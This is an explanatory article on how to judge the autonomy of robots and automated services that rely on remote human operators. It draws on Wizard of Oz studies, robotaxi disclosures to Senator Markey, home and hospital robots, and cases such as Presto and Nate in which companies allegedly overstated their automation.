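# Judging a robot's or AI system's autonomy when human operators stand behind it

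## What operators do behind autonomous systems

Many robots and online services that appear autonomous have human operators, who control, advise or correct the system while it is working, usually from elsewhere. When a delivery robot gets stuck at a lift door, it may send its camera feed to an office in another city, where an operator steers it clear or tells it to wait for the next lift. Engineers have built machines this way for decades. The National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, described the difference between a robot and a remotely controlled one as fuzzy and a matter of degree. Control ranges from a person directing every motion to the machine doing nearly everything, and in between the two share control or trade it back and forth.

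Operators often train a system as well as intervene in its work, and sometimes they also arrange its surroundings and choose its tasks. This makes the system's autonomy hard to judge. An intervention is any operator input that changes what the system would otherwise have done. Developers often cite a fall in interventions as a sign that a system is learning to do without help, but the fall may also come from changes to its surroundings or tasks.

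### Four arrangements

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a machine's movements from a distance. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for a robot with a human-like body. Sensors or a joystick capture the operator's movements, software converts them into movements the robot's joints can make, and a network carries the commands. Cameras show the operator the scene, and some systems also have devices that reproduce touch. Long distances and poor networks add delay and lose data, which makes the robot harder to control. In the simplest form of teleoperation, the operator does the perceiving and deciding. If a robot folds a shirt well this way, that is good evidence about its hands and its network link, but almost no evidence about whether it could fold one alone.

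Remote assistance is advice or approval sent to a system that keeps controlling its own movements. The clearest legal definition is for road vehicles. Under rules the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, a remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and can set new goals or tasks for it. Someone who remotely brakes, steers, accelerates or changes gear in real time is a remote driver. The rules group both jobs with customer support and dispatching under "remote operations support", so readers can learn little from a headcount of support staff about how many of them can drive a vehicle remotely.

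An operator's advice may matter as much as steering when evaluating a robot's autonomy, because one click on "go ahead" can determine whether the robot finishes a delivery or waits in a corridor all night.

In human fallback, a person takes over or advises when the system cannot proceed. Driving regulations use "fallback" more broadly, for any response to a system failure or to leaving the conditions the system was designed for. The automated system may carry out that response itself by coming to a stable stop, which can be safe but leave the job undone. The California DMV has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it away. Similarly, a hospital robot that stops in a corridor is usually harmless, but the medicine does not arrive. A simple count of interventions does not distinguish those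 that avert harm from those that only save a delivery.

The last arrangement is the Wizard of Oz trial, a study in which a hidden person, the wizard, produces some or all of the behaviour that users take to be the machine's. The wizard may handle a single function, such as recognising speech, or control the entire robot. The method usually differs from ordinary teleoperation only in that the operator is concealed, since the same joystick can serve for both. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (2025), a review of 70 studies of robots that help people through social contact, gives the main reasons for keeping a person in control: often the technology is not ready, and sometimes the task is risky or somebody has to be clearly accountable for it. The review also reports an objection from other researchers that a participant in such a trial is really interacting with another human through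 a robot. Others object on ethical grounds, because the method deceives the participant and makes the operator carry out the deception.

### Where the wizard came from

The psychologist J. F. Kelley recalls in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (2018) that he coined the name "Wizard of Oz" around 1980, while a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, and that a real curtain hid him from his participants. Colleagues in the laboratory of his supervisor, Alphonse Chapanis, had already run studies with an experimenter secretly or openly in the loop. Kelley went further and used the experimenter's interventions to train the software until it could work without him.

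Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes how he built CAL, an appointment calendar that accepted typed English. He interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars, and then wrote the database functions. Next he ran sessions in which he alone played the part of the language software. He used what people typed to make a first, crude language processor. Fifteen more participants then used the program while he watched from another room on a screen that copied theirs. When CAL made a mistake, he stepped in to keep the conversation going. After each session he added to its dictionary and code to handle what that participant had typed. He also re-ran difficult inputs from earlier sessions to check that a new fix had not broken an old one.

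CAL quickly came to need its operator less. In his record of the dictionary's growth, the first participant added 55 words and the second only 22. By about the tenth hour-long session, the growth had nearly levelled off, and after the fifteenth participant he had to intervene very little.

By this point Kelley had a falling curve of interventions, roughly what the manager of a robot fleet has today. To measure performance, he froze the program, stopped intervening and gave CAL to six new people rather than relying on the curve. They stored 87 appointments, three of which were wrong and never corrected, a success rate of 97 percent. The rate falls to 92 percent if errors that users noticed and fixed, and inputs that CAL gave up on, also count as failures. It falls to 86 percent if the five occasions when CAL had to ask the user what was meant count too.

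All three uncorrected errors came from one participant who typed times without a colon, "630" for "6:30". Another failure came from a date range written in a form that no development participant had used. Kelley could teach CAL only what his earlier users happened to type, and interventions had become rare before anyone typed these forms. The intervention rate was low in the fifteenth session, but the next six participants still exposed these gaps.

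The final test kept some of the help that earlier participants had. People still typed on a keyboard with most of its function keys disabled and went through the same short introduction. More important, CAL dealt only with calendars, and Kelley credits that restriction with keeping people's language simple enough for a simple program. This is not a flaw in the study, since he set out to build a calendar. But the program achieved its 86 to 97 percent with that keyboard and subject, and the figure would probably have been lower on a broader task.

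Other researchers soon adopted the same loop. Good, Whiteside and colleagues had a hidden operator translate any command their system failed to recognise, so that beginners didn't get a string of error messages. They then revised the software so that the next version would need the operator less.

### One arrangement, three purposes

Kelley used the first sessions to study users before the machine worked. Commercial services now use much the same set-up to keep running when the machine fails. Waymo's remote staff, for example, advise its robotaxis on request. A third purpose is to collect training data, because each rescue produces a record of a hard situation and a workable response to it. A single session can serve more than one purpose. The owner of a NEO, 1X's home robot, can book a company employee to guide it through an unfamiliar chore, which gets the chore done and also teaches the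 robot.

Combining service, testing and data gathering is efficient for the company, but it makes autonomy harder to measure because each purpose calls for different behaviour from the operator. Someone running a service should step in early, before a customer notices a problem. A tester would rather let the mistake happen, at least when it is harmless, to see whether the robot recovers. Someone gathering data may step in when nothing is wrong, to demonstrate a better way. The same robot on the same route could therefore have three quite different intervention counts, depending on what its operators were asked to do.

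### What the people contribute

The most obvious thing operators do is prevent failures, and even this can go unrecorded. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of street delivery robots, found human workers following the robots along their whole routes. The workers had to keep out of sight, sometimes by hiding in nearby buildings, and came out when a customer struggled to collect an order. The study's term for this is "staged autonomy". A log of remote commands would not include any of this work.

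Operators also teach the systems they stand behind. Kelley did so by hand, one dictionary entry at a time, while companies now retrain a model on what their robots encounter in service. Diligent Robotics, for example, does this with Moxi, a robot that carries supplies in American hospitals. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the firm has worked in more than 25 hospitals and uses the fleet's experience to improve the model that runs the new version. Teaching is the only kind of operator help that changes the robot itself, so its effects are the most likely to carry over to a new building where nobody is watching.

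Companies also prepare the site where a robot will work. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals* (2020), Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, described how the company did this for its robot Moxi. Visual cues in each supply room let the robot determine its location. Every patient room needed a drop-off point outside the door, and where a hospital had no suitable drawer, the company put up something like a mailbox. In one Houston hospital, people wanting selfies would delay the robot for 10 or 15 minutes on a particular skyway, while a hallway two floors down was always empty. Sending the robot through the empty hallway makes its trips faster and avoids many awkward encounters, but it doesn't make the robot any better at getting through a crowd.

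Without such preparation, delivery robots can do worse than people. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* reports that two robots at a hospital in China, which had built no dedicated route for them, were far slower and less flexible than staff on foot, who continued to make most of the deliveries. Site work may matter less as robots improve. According to The Robot Report, Diligent now says that Moxi 2.0 needs no changes to a building, but someone can still choose a quiet hallway for it to work in.

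Finally, people decide which jobs the robot gets. Thomaz told IEEE Spectrum that the company had turned down a small share of requests because the items were too heavy for Moxi's arm or too wide for its gripper. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a review of hospital studies, describes TUG, a robotic medicine cart that delivered most drugs, but not controlled ones or any that a patient needed at once. Pharmacy staff called the cart, loaded it and entered the order of its stops. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that TUG's delivery record provides no evidence of how it would handle urgent deliveries.

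People who aren't called operators do much of this work. Nurses who received medicines from TUG complained that they now had to sort and store them, which technicians had done before. In the street study, café and shop staff had to fit their work around the robots' arrivals, and one who was alone at the counter could not keep up. If a fleet's remote interventions fall while the nurses' chores grow, some of the help has only shifted from remote operators to nurses.

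### An invented fleet, and the question it raises

An invented fleet, with invented figures, illustrates the difficulty. A company runs delivery robots that carry supplies and medicines to hospital wards. Remote operators step in when they see trouble or when a robot sends a request for help. The company counts deliveries and interventions each month.

| Period | Deliveries | Interventions | Interventions per 100 deliveries |
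|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Months 2 to 5 | 10,000 | 361 | 3.6 |
| Month 6 | 4,000 | 80 | 2 |
| All six months | 15,000 | 641 | 4.3 |

The intervention rate (interventions divided by the amount of work) fell tenfold between month 1 and month 6. The 4,000 deliveries in month 6 needed 80 interventions, whereas at the month 1 rate they would have needed 800. A company with these figures would be tempted to announce that its robots are nearly ready for unsupervised operation, in which no person watches or stands ready to step in.

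Perhaps they are. But if the operators or their colleagues prevented failures, made corrections that trained the robots, had awkward doors propped open, and decided which deliveries went by robot, it is unclear what the tenfold fall shows.

The drop in the intervention rate need not mean that the robots learned anything. Suppose trips involving a lift need 38 interventions per 100 and single-floor trips need 2. If the fleet makes 500 of each in month 1, it needs 190 plus 10, or 200 interventions. If dispatchers have stopped sending robots into lifts by month 6, 4,000 single-floor trips need 80. Both totals match the table, even though the robots have not improved. Propping open the awkward doors could produce a similar curve. Tired operators could too, because they miss mistakes. Deliveries per month quadrupled, and if the number of operators did not, each had more robots to watch and would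 probably have missed more.

The drop in the rate can also understate how much the robots improved. If the company spent those months expanding into older buildings with narrow corridors and slow lifts, the work got harder while the rate fell, and the robots may have improved by more than a factor of ten.

The totals also don't show what would have happened in the 80 cases in month 6 if nobody had stepped in. Some robots might have freed themselves a minute later, others might have left a ward without supplies until morning, and one might have rolled into a patient.

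## Mapping the operator's role in a deployed system

Interpreting the hospital fleet's 80 interventions in month 6 requires knowing how its operators work. An evaluation should therefore begin by mapping the operator's role, and five questions are usually enough: who starts the contact, what the operator can command, whether the machine can refuse a command, what it does while it waits, and how many machines one operator serves.

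For road vehicles, most of the public answers come from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions about remote operators to seven companies that run or test self-driving vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the truck company Aurora. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox had also replied by the end of March. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on these replies, and the senator's staff describe it as the first detailed examination of the operators' role. The companies were writing to a critic, so their letters are better evidence of what the operators' equipment allows than of how well the arrangement works.

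The table gives short answers for two robotaxi services and for NEO, 1X's home robot.

| Question | Waymo robotaxi | Tesla robotaxi | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact? | The car's software | The car's software or a passenger | The owner, who books a session |
| What can the operator command? | Answers to questions, suggested paths | Advice, new waypoints, short nudges, direct driving at up to 10 mph | The robot's movements, through a VR headset |
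| Can the machine refuse? | Yes, it can reject advice | Its software must grant direct control | The owner can keep the operator out |
| What does it do while it waits? | Stays in control, and often settles the question itself | Drives on if it can, otherwise stays put | Leaves the unfamiliar chore undone |
| How many machines per operator? | About 43 in the fleet for each agent on duty | Not disclosed | One during a session |

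### Who starts the contact

A Waymo car's software contacts an agent when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue. Nobody watches the car between requests. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a pool of agents, each of whom takes a request from one car, usually handles it in seconds and returns to the pool. Tesla's operators also work through a queue of requests, some from passengers. Zoox staff monitor the fleet, but they too give guidance only when a vehicle's software requests it.

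The system therefore requests nearly all interventions in these services. An unrequested intervention is one that the operator starts unasked, as when someone watching a hospital robot sees it rolling towards a wet floor and steps in. A machine can ask for help only when its software detects a problem. If a car misreads a scene and does not detect the error, it sends no request, and an operator who is waiting for requests cannot correct it. A low count of requested interventions could mean that a car rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely detects them. An evaluator needs other evidence, such as crash records, to tell which.

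The owner starts NEO's sessions, so they fit neither description. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, call the employee who guides the robot a "1X Expert", and the company calls the arrangement Expert Mode. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, experts can connect only at a time the owner has set, and only after the owner lets them in by voice command or phone. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control.

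The number of sessions depends partly on what owners expect of the robot. An owner who has seen it struggle with the dishwasher may book help every evening, and one who dislikes a stranger looking around the kitchen may never book any. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a headset, so a full count of its operators would include them.

In a podcast interview covered by Xataka, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said instead that a remote operator steps in when the robot's model fails, and that the recording becomes especially valuable training data. This is hard to reconcile with sessions that owners book in advance. Anyone evaluating NEO should find out whether both happen, because only the unplanned interventions would leave a record of unforeseen failures.

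### Commands and refusals

Waymo's agents do jobs ranging from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres proposed by the vehicle that may fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. An evaluator learns nothing about driving from a litter check, but a vehicle that needs approval for an unusual manoeuvre may not finish the trip without it. If a company counts both as "assistance", its total is hard to use.

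Tesla's operators can do more. Besides giving advice, they can change a destination or waypoint, reboot the system, unlock the doors and nudge the car a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and the speed cannot then exceed 10 mph. Another passage in the letter allows direct control to begin only from a standstill. Under California's definitions this would be remote driving, whatever the operator's job title. Tesla presents it as a rare measure for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to fetch it.

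Waymo states that it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of mid-February 2026, Waymo's staff had used this tool only in training.

All the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Waymo pointed to a video in which one of its cars delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it. In that case, the car can check the advice against its own sensors. It has much less to check against when the software requests help because it can't interpret a situation itself. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.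 An evaluator should ask which kinds of advice the machine can check, rather than accept a general assurance that it can reject dangerous advice.

NEO's operator controls the robot's body directly. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the operators wear Quest 3 headsets, and that the robot did nothing autonomously when it performed chores for a Wall Street Journal reporter. SMARTmania reports that at one of these early press trials, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. Road to VR attributes some of the awkwardness to the headset, which doesn't let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or hard. The trial therefore showed little of what NEO could do alone, and the controls may have made its hands look clumsier than they are.

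Few customers, if any, have been able to test the arrangement at home. In April, 1X (2026) announced the start of full production at its Californian factory, with the first robots going to its laboratory and to internal home testing. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the company was still taking pre-orders in the autumn and was due to start US deliveries before the end of the year.

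Human operators are still part of what 1X sells. In January 2026, 1X introduced a model meant to take over some of their work, though it then needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. In July, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a demonstration video. Børnich hopes for a fully autonomous robot but told his podcast hosts that teleoperation will never disappear. He uses it to attend meetings through a NEO when he is travelling.

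Some factory robots begin with an operator doing the entire job. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) starts its wheeled humanoid, AIR, on every task under a person's control. It trains the robot on recordings of these runs until AIR can do the task itself, which typically takes up to a month. The operator then stays on hand for anything the robot has not seen before. Because the operator makes the robot useful to the customer from the first shift, the amount of work done is a poor measure of how much the robot does alone.

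Embodied AI also reports 98 percent reliability on a cable-handling task, against a target of 90 percent. That result came from a different machine, its two-arm industrial cell. A buyer should ask whether an operator was on hand during the test.

### Waiting, and the delay on the line

Some machines keep working while they wait for an operator. A Waymo car stays in control of its driving, and the company says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Motional's cars come to a safe stop or make another safe manoeuvre when they request help. If remote staff cannot resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

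When a machine keeps trying to solve its problem while it waits for help, slower operators intervene less often. Suppose half of the hospital robots that call for help would free themselves within a minute. If operators respond at once, 80 calls lead to 80 interventions. If they respond after a minute, the same calls lead to 40. The company could halve its intervention rate by understaffing the control room, and the only visible drawback would be some late deliveries.

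A small part of the wait is latency, the time a message takes to travel between the machine and the operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, an operator abroad sees the road as it was a quarter of a second ago, and any command takes another quarter of a second to arrive. In that half-second, a car travelling at 30 mph covers nearly seven metres, while a hospital robot at walking pace covers well under one.

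A half-second delay could be disastrous for someone steering a car remotely in traffic. It matters much less for a remote agent who only advises the car, because the car keeps controlling itself and the agent takes seconds to respond anyway. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

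The figures it collected vary a good deal. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds one way and Nuro 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the operator but only 80 to come back. Some delays were longer than typical, reaching 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox. Waymo's numbers are medians, not averages as the senator's staff treat them, so half of its messages take longer, by an amount the company has not published. Tesla gave no figure, although latency matters most for Tesla because it is the only one of the seven companies that lets operators drive its cars.

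A hospital trial should measure the delay on the network that the robots will use in service, because a longer delay may prevent an operator on another continent from rescuing a robot that an operator in the next room could rescue.

### Machines per operator

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent, although some of the cars must have been parked or charging. This ratio is a crude guide to how independent the cars are, because 70 people could be handling a few long emergencies an hour or thousands of quick questions.

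Tesla named its two operator centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but did not disclose how many people work in them. Its March letter describes a robotaxi service in Austin, which has since spread to Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, according to Fakti.bg's *Мъск обяви нови срокове за роботакситата, хуманоида Optimus и чиповете за Tesla*. Any map of the operator's role should carry a date, because even a complete answer from March would now need updating.

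### The figure that all seven companies withheld

Markey asked each company how often remote sessions took place, per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them changed the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven gave a number. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora varies. Tesla did not address the question. May Mobility argued that, without standard definitions, the figures would not be comparable and could mislead. Waymo said the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress.

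Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. It added that the raw number is not material to judging the system's performance, because so many requests resolve themselves. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, and that figure would have addressed the objection. May Mobility's point about definitions is also good, though it seems a better reason to publish the definition with the number than to withhold both.

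Markey's office sees the refusals as hiding key information about how autonomous the vehicles are. The refusals do not show that interventions are frequent. A company with a very low intervention rate would have some reason to advertise it, but might also prefer not to tell its rivals how far ahead it was.

Motional came closest to an answer. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. The company credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. Its cars may need much less help than before, but the drop in share cannot establish that. If there were 100 interactions in 2022, about 90 involved static obstacles and 10 involved other things. If the other kinds have stayed equally common, the same mileage would now produce about 11 interactions, fewer than one of them about an obstacle. But if the other kinds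 have become more common, the total could still be 100, with 6 about obstacles and 94 about other things. Motional also still typically runs its cars with a person on board, according to Markey's office, and that person may deal with some problems before they reach the remote staff.

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies in the investigation with operators abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's staff object that these agents have slower connections, may fall under foreign laws and have not passed a test on American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains them in the local rules where its cars drive, and that a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

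The staff found no federal standards for any of this work and call on policymakers to set clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further.

### Whether advice makes a machine dependent

The companies' main defence is that their agents advise the vehicle but do not drive it. An agent may suggest a path, but the vehicle's software decides whether to take it, controls every movement and handles anything urgent. Waymo's agents play no part in avoiding collisions. In 2025 Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance, partly to check that the work met the industry's definition and did not amount to remote driving. If all of this is right, losing the operator may cause inconvenience but should not make the vehicle dangerous.

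Markey's office replies that a car still relies heavily on people if they often help it find its way, even if they never touch the controls. As evidence of safety, several companies had said that their vehicles pull over or stop when they cannot get a timely response from an operator. The senator's staff read this as a concession that the vehicle needs an operator to get through an uncertain situation, and add that the companies are assuming the vehicle can get off the road unaided.

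The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about safety and the other about whether the car can do the whole job alone. A car can stop safely and still not get its passenger to the airport. The companies' distinction between advising a car and steering it matters for safety, provided that the software catches bad advice. Markey's staff have the stronger argument on whether the car can do the whole job alone, because a car that cannot proceed without an operator's advice depends on the operator, just as a car that the operator steers does.

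Stopping when the connection drops is weaker evidence of dependence than they suggest, though. Motional says it brings its cars to a safe state in these cases out of caution and to keep track of the fleet, so a car might stop on a trip it could have finished. To settle the matter, we would need to know what share of trips would have failed without advice. The figures Markey requested would have put an upper limit on that share, since a trip on which no operator changed anything cannot have depended on an operator for its route.

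### The same 80 interventions under different arrangements

If the hospital fleet again records 80 interventions in 4,000 deliveries, but its operators work as Waymo's do, each intervention means that a robot asked for help and the answer changed what it did. At least 3,920 deliveries went ahead without such help. Some of those may still have gone wrong, because a robot that leaves medicine at the wrong ward without detecting the mistake does not ask for help.

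If the operators worked as Tesla's do, the reported intervention rate would depend heavily on what the company chose to count. If it counted only the times someone drove a robot directly, its 80 interventions would be the cases in which advice had already failed, and there might also be several hundred uncounted nudges and waypoint changes. These are interventions too, because they change what the robot would have done. A company that left them out could give its robots far more help than one using Waymo's arrangement and still report the same rate.

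Under NEO's arrangement, the 80 would be sessions that nurses had booked, and an operator might have carried out each of those deliveries from start to finish. The operators would then have done 2 percent of the work, probably including much of the hardest. The count would fall if the robots improved, or if the nurses tired of booking sessions and took the supplies themselves.

AIR's first month on a job shows how misleading an intervention count can be. An operator who takes control at the start of a shift and gives it back at the end has intervened once. If a shift covers 20 deliveries, 80 such interventions account for 1,600 deliveries, or 40 percent of the month's work, yet the intervention rate is still 2 per 100 deliveries. A log that also recorded how long each intervention lasted and which deliveries it covered would show how much of the work operators did.

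In the invented company's fleet, operators intervene either when a robot requests help or when they see trouble themselves. Its 80 interventions therefore include responses to problems the robots detected, responses to problems only a person noticed, and any false alarms by nervous operators. The company needs to separate these before it compares month 6 with month 1, because giving operators too many robots to watch would reduce only the unrequested interventions.

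## Checking a claim of autonomy when operators may be hidden

The companies that answered Senator Markey openly employ remote operators. An outside evaluator has less information when a company denies that people help its system, or never mentions them. The evaluator can still ask for a written definition of "automated", inspect event logs and payrolls, time the system's responses, set tasks that the company does not expect, and run the system with the operators' connection cut. Each check can miss something, so it is best to use several.

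### Help, silence and false statements

Critics who call a product "fake AI" may mean that people help it, that the company did not disclose the help, or that the company made a false statement about it. Each charge requires different evidence.

Some companies openly disclose that a person is controlling their robot. Boston Dynamics first demonstrated its humanoid robot Atlas in public in January 2026 at CES, a technology show in Las Vegas. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, the robot picked itself up from the floor, walked around for several minutes and waved to the crowd. Zachary Jackowski, who manages the company's humanoid robots, said an engineer was piloting it from nearby. A viewer who knows this can admire the robot's balance without assuming that it chose where to walk. 1X has also disclosed that people operate NEO.

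Tesla was less forthcoming in October 2024, when its Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks at a company event in California. Bloomberg reported afterwards that staff had remotely controlled some of what the robots did. The Atlas and Optimus demonstrations are about equally weak as evidence of autonomy, but guests at the Tesla event were more likely to think the robots were acting on their own, because Tesla had not announced that people were supplying some of the conversation and judgement.

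Robots at such shows may usually be remote-controlled. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told AFP in June 2026 that most humanoids people see are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores. His remark, reported in The Standard, is an insider's impression rather than a count.

False statements about human help have led to legal action in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). In a civil complaint, the SEC (2025) accuses Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $42 million by lying about its automation. Saniger also faces criminal charges and has pleaded not guilty. A June summary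 by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, *The First Real Test* (2026), describes both cases against him as in their early stages, so the claims about Nate below are allegations.

An evaluator cannot count on regulators to find hidden operators. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports that the SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September. None of the three was about people secretly doing a machine's work.

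### What counts as automated

Presto's case shows why the definition of "intervention" should come first. Its product, Presto Voice, takes spoken orders from drivers, and the company told investors that more than 95 percent of orders went through without intervention. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. In the first version built on Presto's own technology, software turned speech into text, and a worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India, then entered every order. An order could therefore count as free of intervention even though a remote worker had entered it.

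Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, and people still entered about 70 percent of its orders. Several executives had seen the problem with the wording. One warned colleagues in October 2022 that "automation rate" implied there was no supervision. Another objected in January 2023 that investors were hearing about 95 percent accuracy while people processed every order. An analyst who covered Presto had assumed that the rate accounted for any human intervention. He or she learned otherwise only from a filing in November 2023, after the SEC began investigating. The next month Presto disclosed that even by its own narrow definition, the average rate at restaurants using its technology was 85 percent.

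If the hospital company used Presto's definition, it would count only help from nurses on the ward, so its figures would omit all 80 remote interventions in month 6.

A vague definition also lets a company answer a different question from the one it was asked. In February 2020 a prospective investor asked Saniger for Nate's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC, he replied that "success" ranged from 93 to 97 percent, looking only at "the automation piece" and assuming that Nate's users represented the entire world. For the company's target customers, he put it above 99 percent. The SEC alleges that people were then completing virtually all the orders by hand. Even without that allegation, the reply should have worried the investor, because Saniger did not say how often a person got involved and based his answer on a set of users that Nate didn't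 have. It would have been better to ask what share of all orders in the previous month no person touched after the customer pressed "buy".

It is just as important to check what total a percentage is based on. Google's Duplex telephones restaurants to book tables. In May 2019, Google told *The New York Times* that people made about 25 percent of the calls from the start. A person also had to step in during about 15 percent of the calls that the software began, according to Android Police's *25 percent of Google Duplex calls are actually conducted by humans* (2019). Out of 100 calls, people made 25 and helped with about 11 of the other 75, which leaves 64 that the software handled alone. Someone who had heard only the 15 percent figure might have guessed 85. A year earlier, Leviathan and Matias (2018) had written in *Google Duplex* that the system completed the majority of its tasks without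 human involvement. The later figures suggest this was true, but a system that needs people for a third of its work can also fit that description.

Definitions could also settle much of the dispute over Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Cameras and sensors record what shoppers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which draws on reporting by The Information, reports about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. More than 1,000 remote workers labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed.

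In 2024, Amazon denied reports that it relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". It said its staff label shopping data to improve the software and do not watch live video to produce receipts. A spokesperson quoted by Tabla added that staff may check "a small minority" of visits when the software cannot determine with confidence what someone took.

The reported figure and Amazon's denial could both be accurate. A worker who checks a recording after the shopper has gone is not watching live video. Some of the 700 reviews may have been used only to train the software, without affecting anyone's receipt. The system may also have improved by 2024, and if it had reached its target, reviews would have been rare enough to call a small minority. Neither of Amazon's statements gives the share of receipts that a person checked or changed before the shopper paid, which is needed to judge how much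 the shops depended on people.

### Logs and payrolls

A definition makes a claim clear enough to check, but the evidence has to come from records. The most useful record is an event log that lists every input to every job, with its time and whether it came from a person or from software. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes a similar record at Nate, an internal "automation rate dashboard". Saniger allegedly restricted access to it on the grounds that the data was a trade secret. According to the SEC, an employee messaged him in June 2021 that the rate was "essentially zero". Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million the same month. An investor would have learned more from the dashboard than from any demonstration.

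Checking a log's entries is safer than trusting its totals. An evaluator can order 50 deliveries, write down the times, and then ask for the log entries for those deliveries. The log may still miss some human help, because people who help on the spot may leave no entry, and an operator working through a software account may appear in it as software.

A log can also record automation accurately without supporting the company's claim. In the autumn of 2021, Nate began completing a significant portion of its orders with "bots", simple programs that worked only on certain websites. Those orders were automated, but they did not show that the app could shop anywhere, which was what Nate had told investors.

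Payrolls are harder to falsify than logs, because operators expect to be paid. Suppose each of the hospital fleet's 4,000 deliveries in month 6 took 20 minutes. Driving the robots the whole way would have taken about 1,330 hours, or more than eight full-time operators at 160 hours a month. The 80 interventions that the company reported, at five minutes each, would have taken less than seven hours. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes four or five staff, however rarely the robots need help, so a payroll with five operators is consistent with the company's account, but one with fifteen needs explaining. Even five operators, if they were busy all the time, could have driven 2,400 of the deliveries. Payroll therefore gives an upper limit on how much the operators helped, and the true amount may be far lower.

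The limit holds only if the payroll covers everyone. Nate's alleged workforce was hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre. Presto's largest customer used an outside supplier's technology, and Presto's executives knew that people gave it some support, but not how much. An auditor could have gone through Presto's own wage bill without finding those people. It is worth asking for invoices from contractors and suppliers too, and for a statement from each supplier about its own staff.

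Staffing records can also show that people are involved without showing what they do. In 2015 Facebook launched M, an assistant that took requests by text message. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that M had "a few dozen" human trainers for a few hundred users. That is many people for an automated service, but you can't tell from the ratio alone which trainers answered customers and which prepared training data, and some did both.

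### Response times

A system that depends on human operators may slow down at particular hours, such as at night, at lunchtime or on busy Monday mornings. An evaluator can repeat the same task throughout the week and plot how long it takes. If a hospital robot hesitates at a blocked door for ten seconds in the afternoon but four minutes at 3 am, fewer operators may be working at night. Even a single timing can help. Saniger allegedly told an investor that Nate processed an average order in ten seconds, which by the SEC's account was much faster than anyone could do it by hand. Timing a few purchases would have tested that claim, at least if Nate had not known who was buying.

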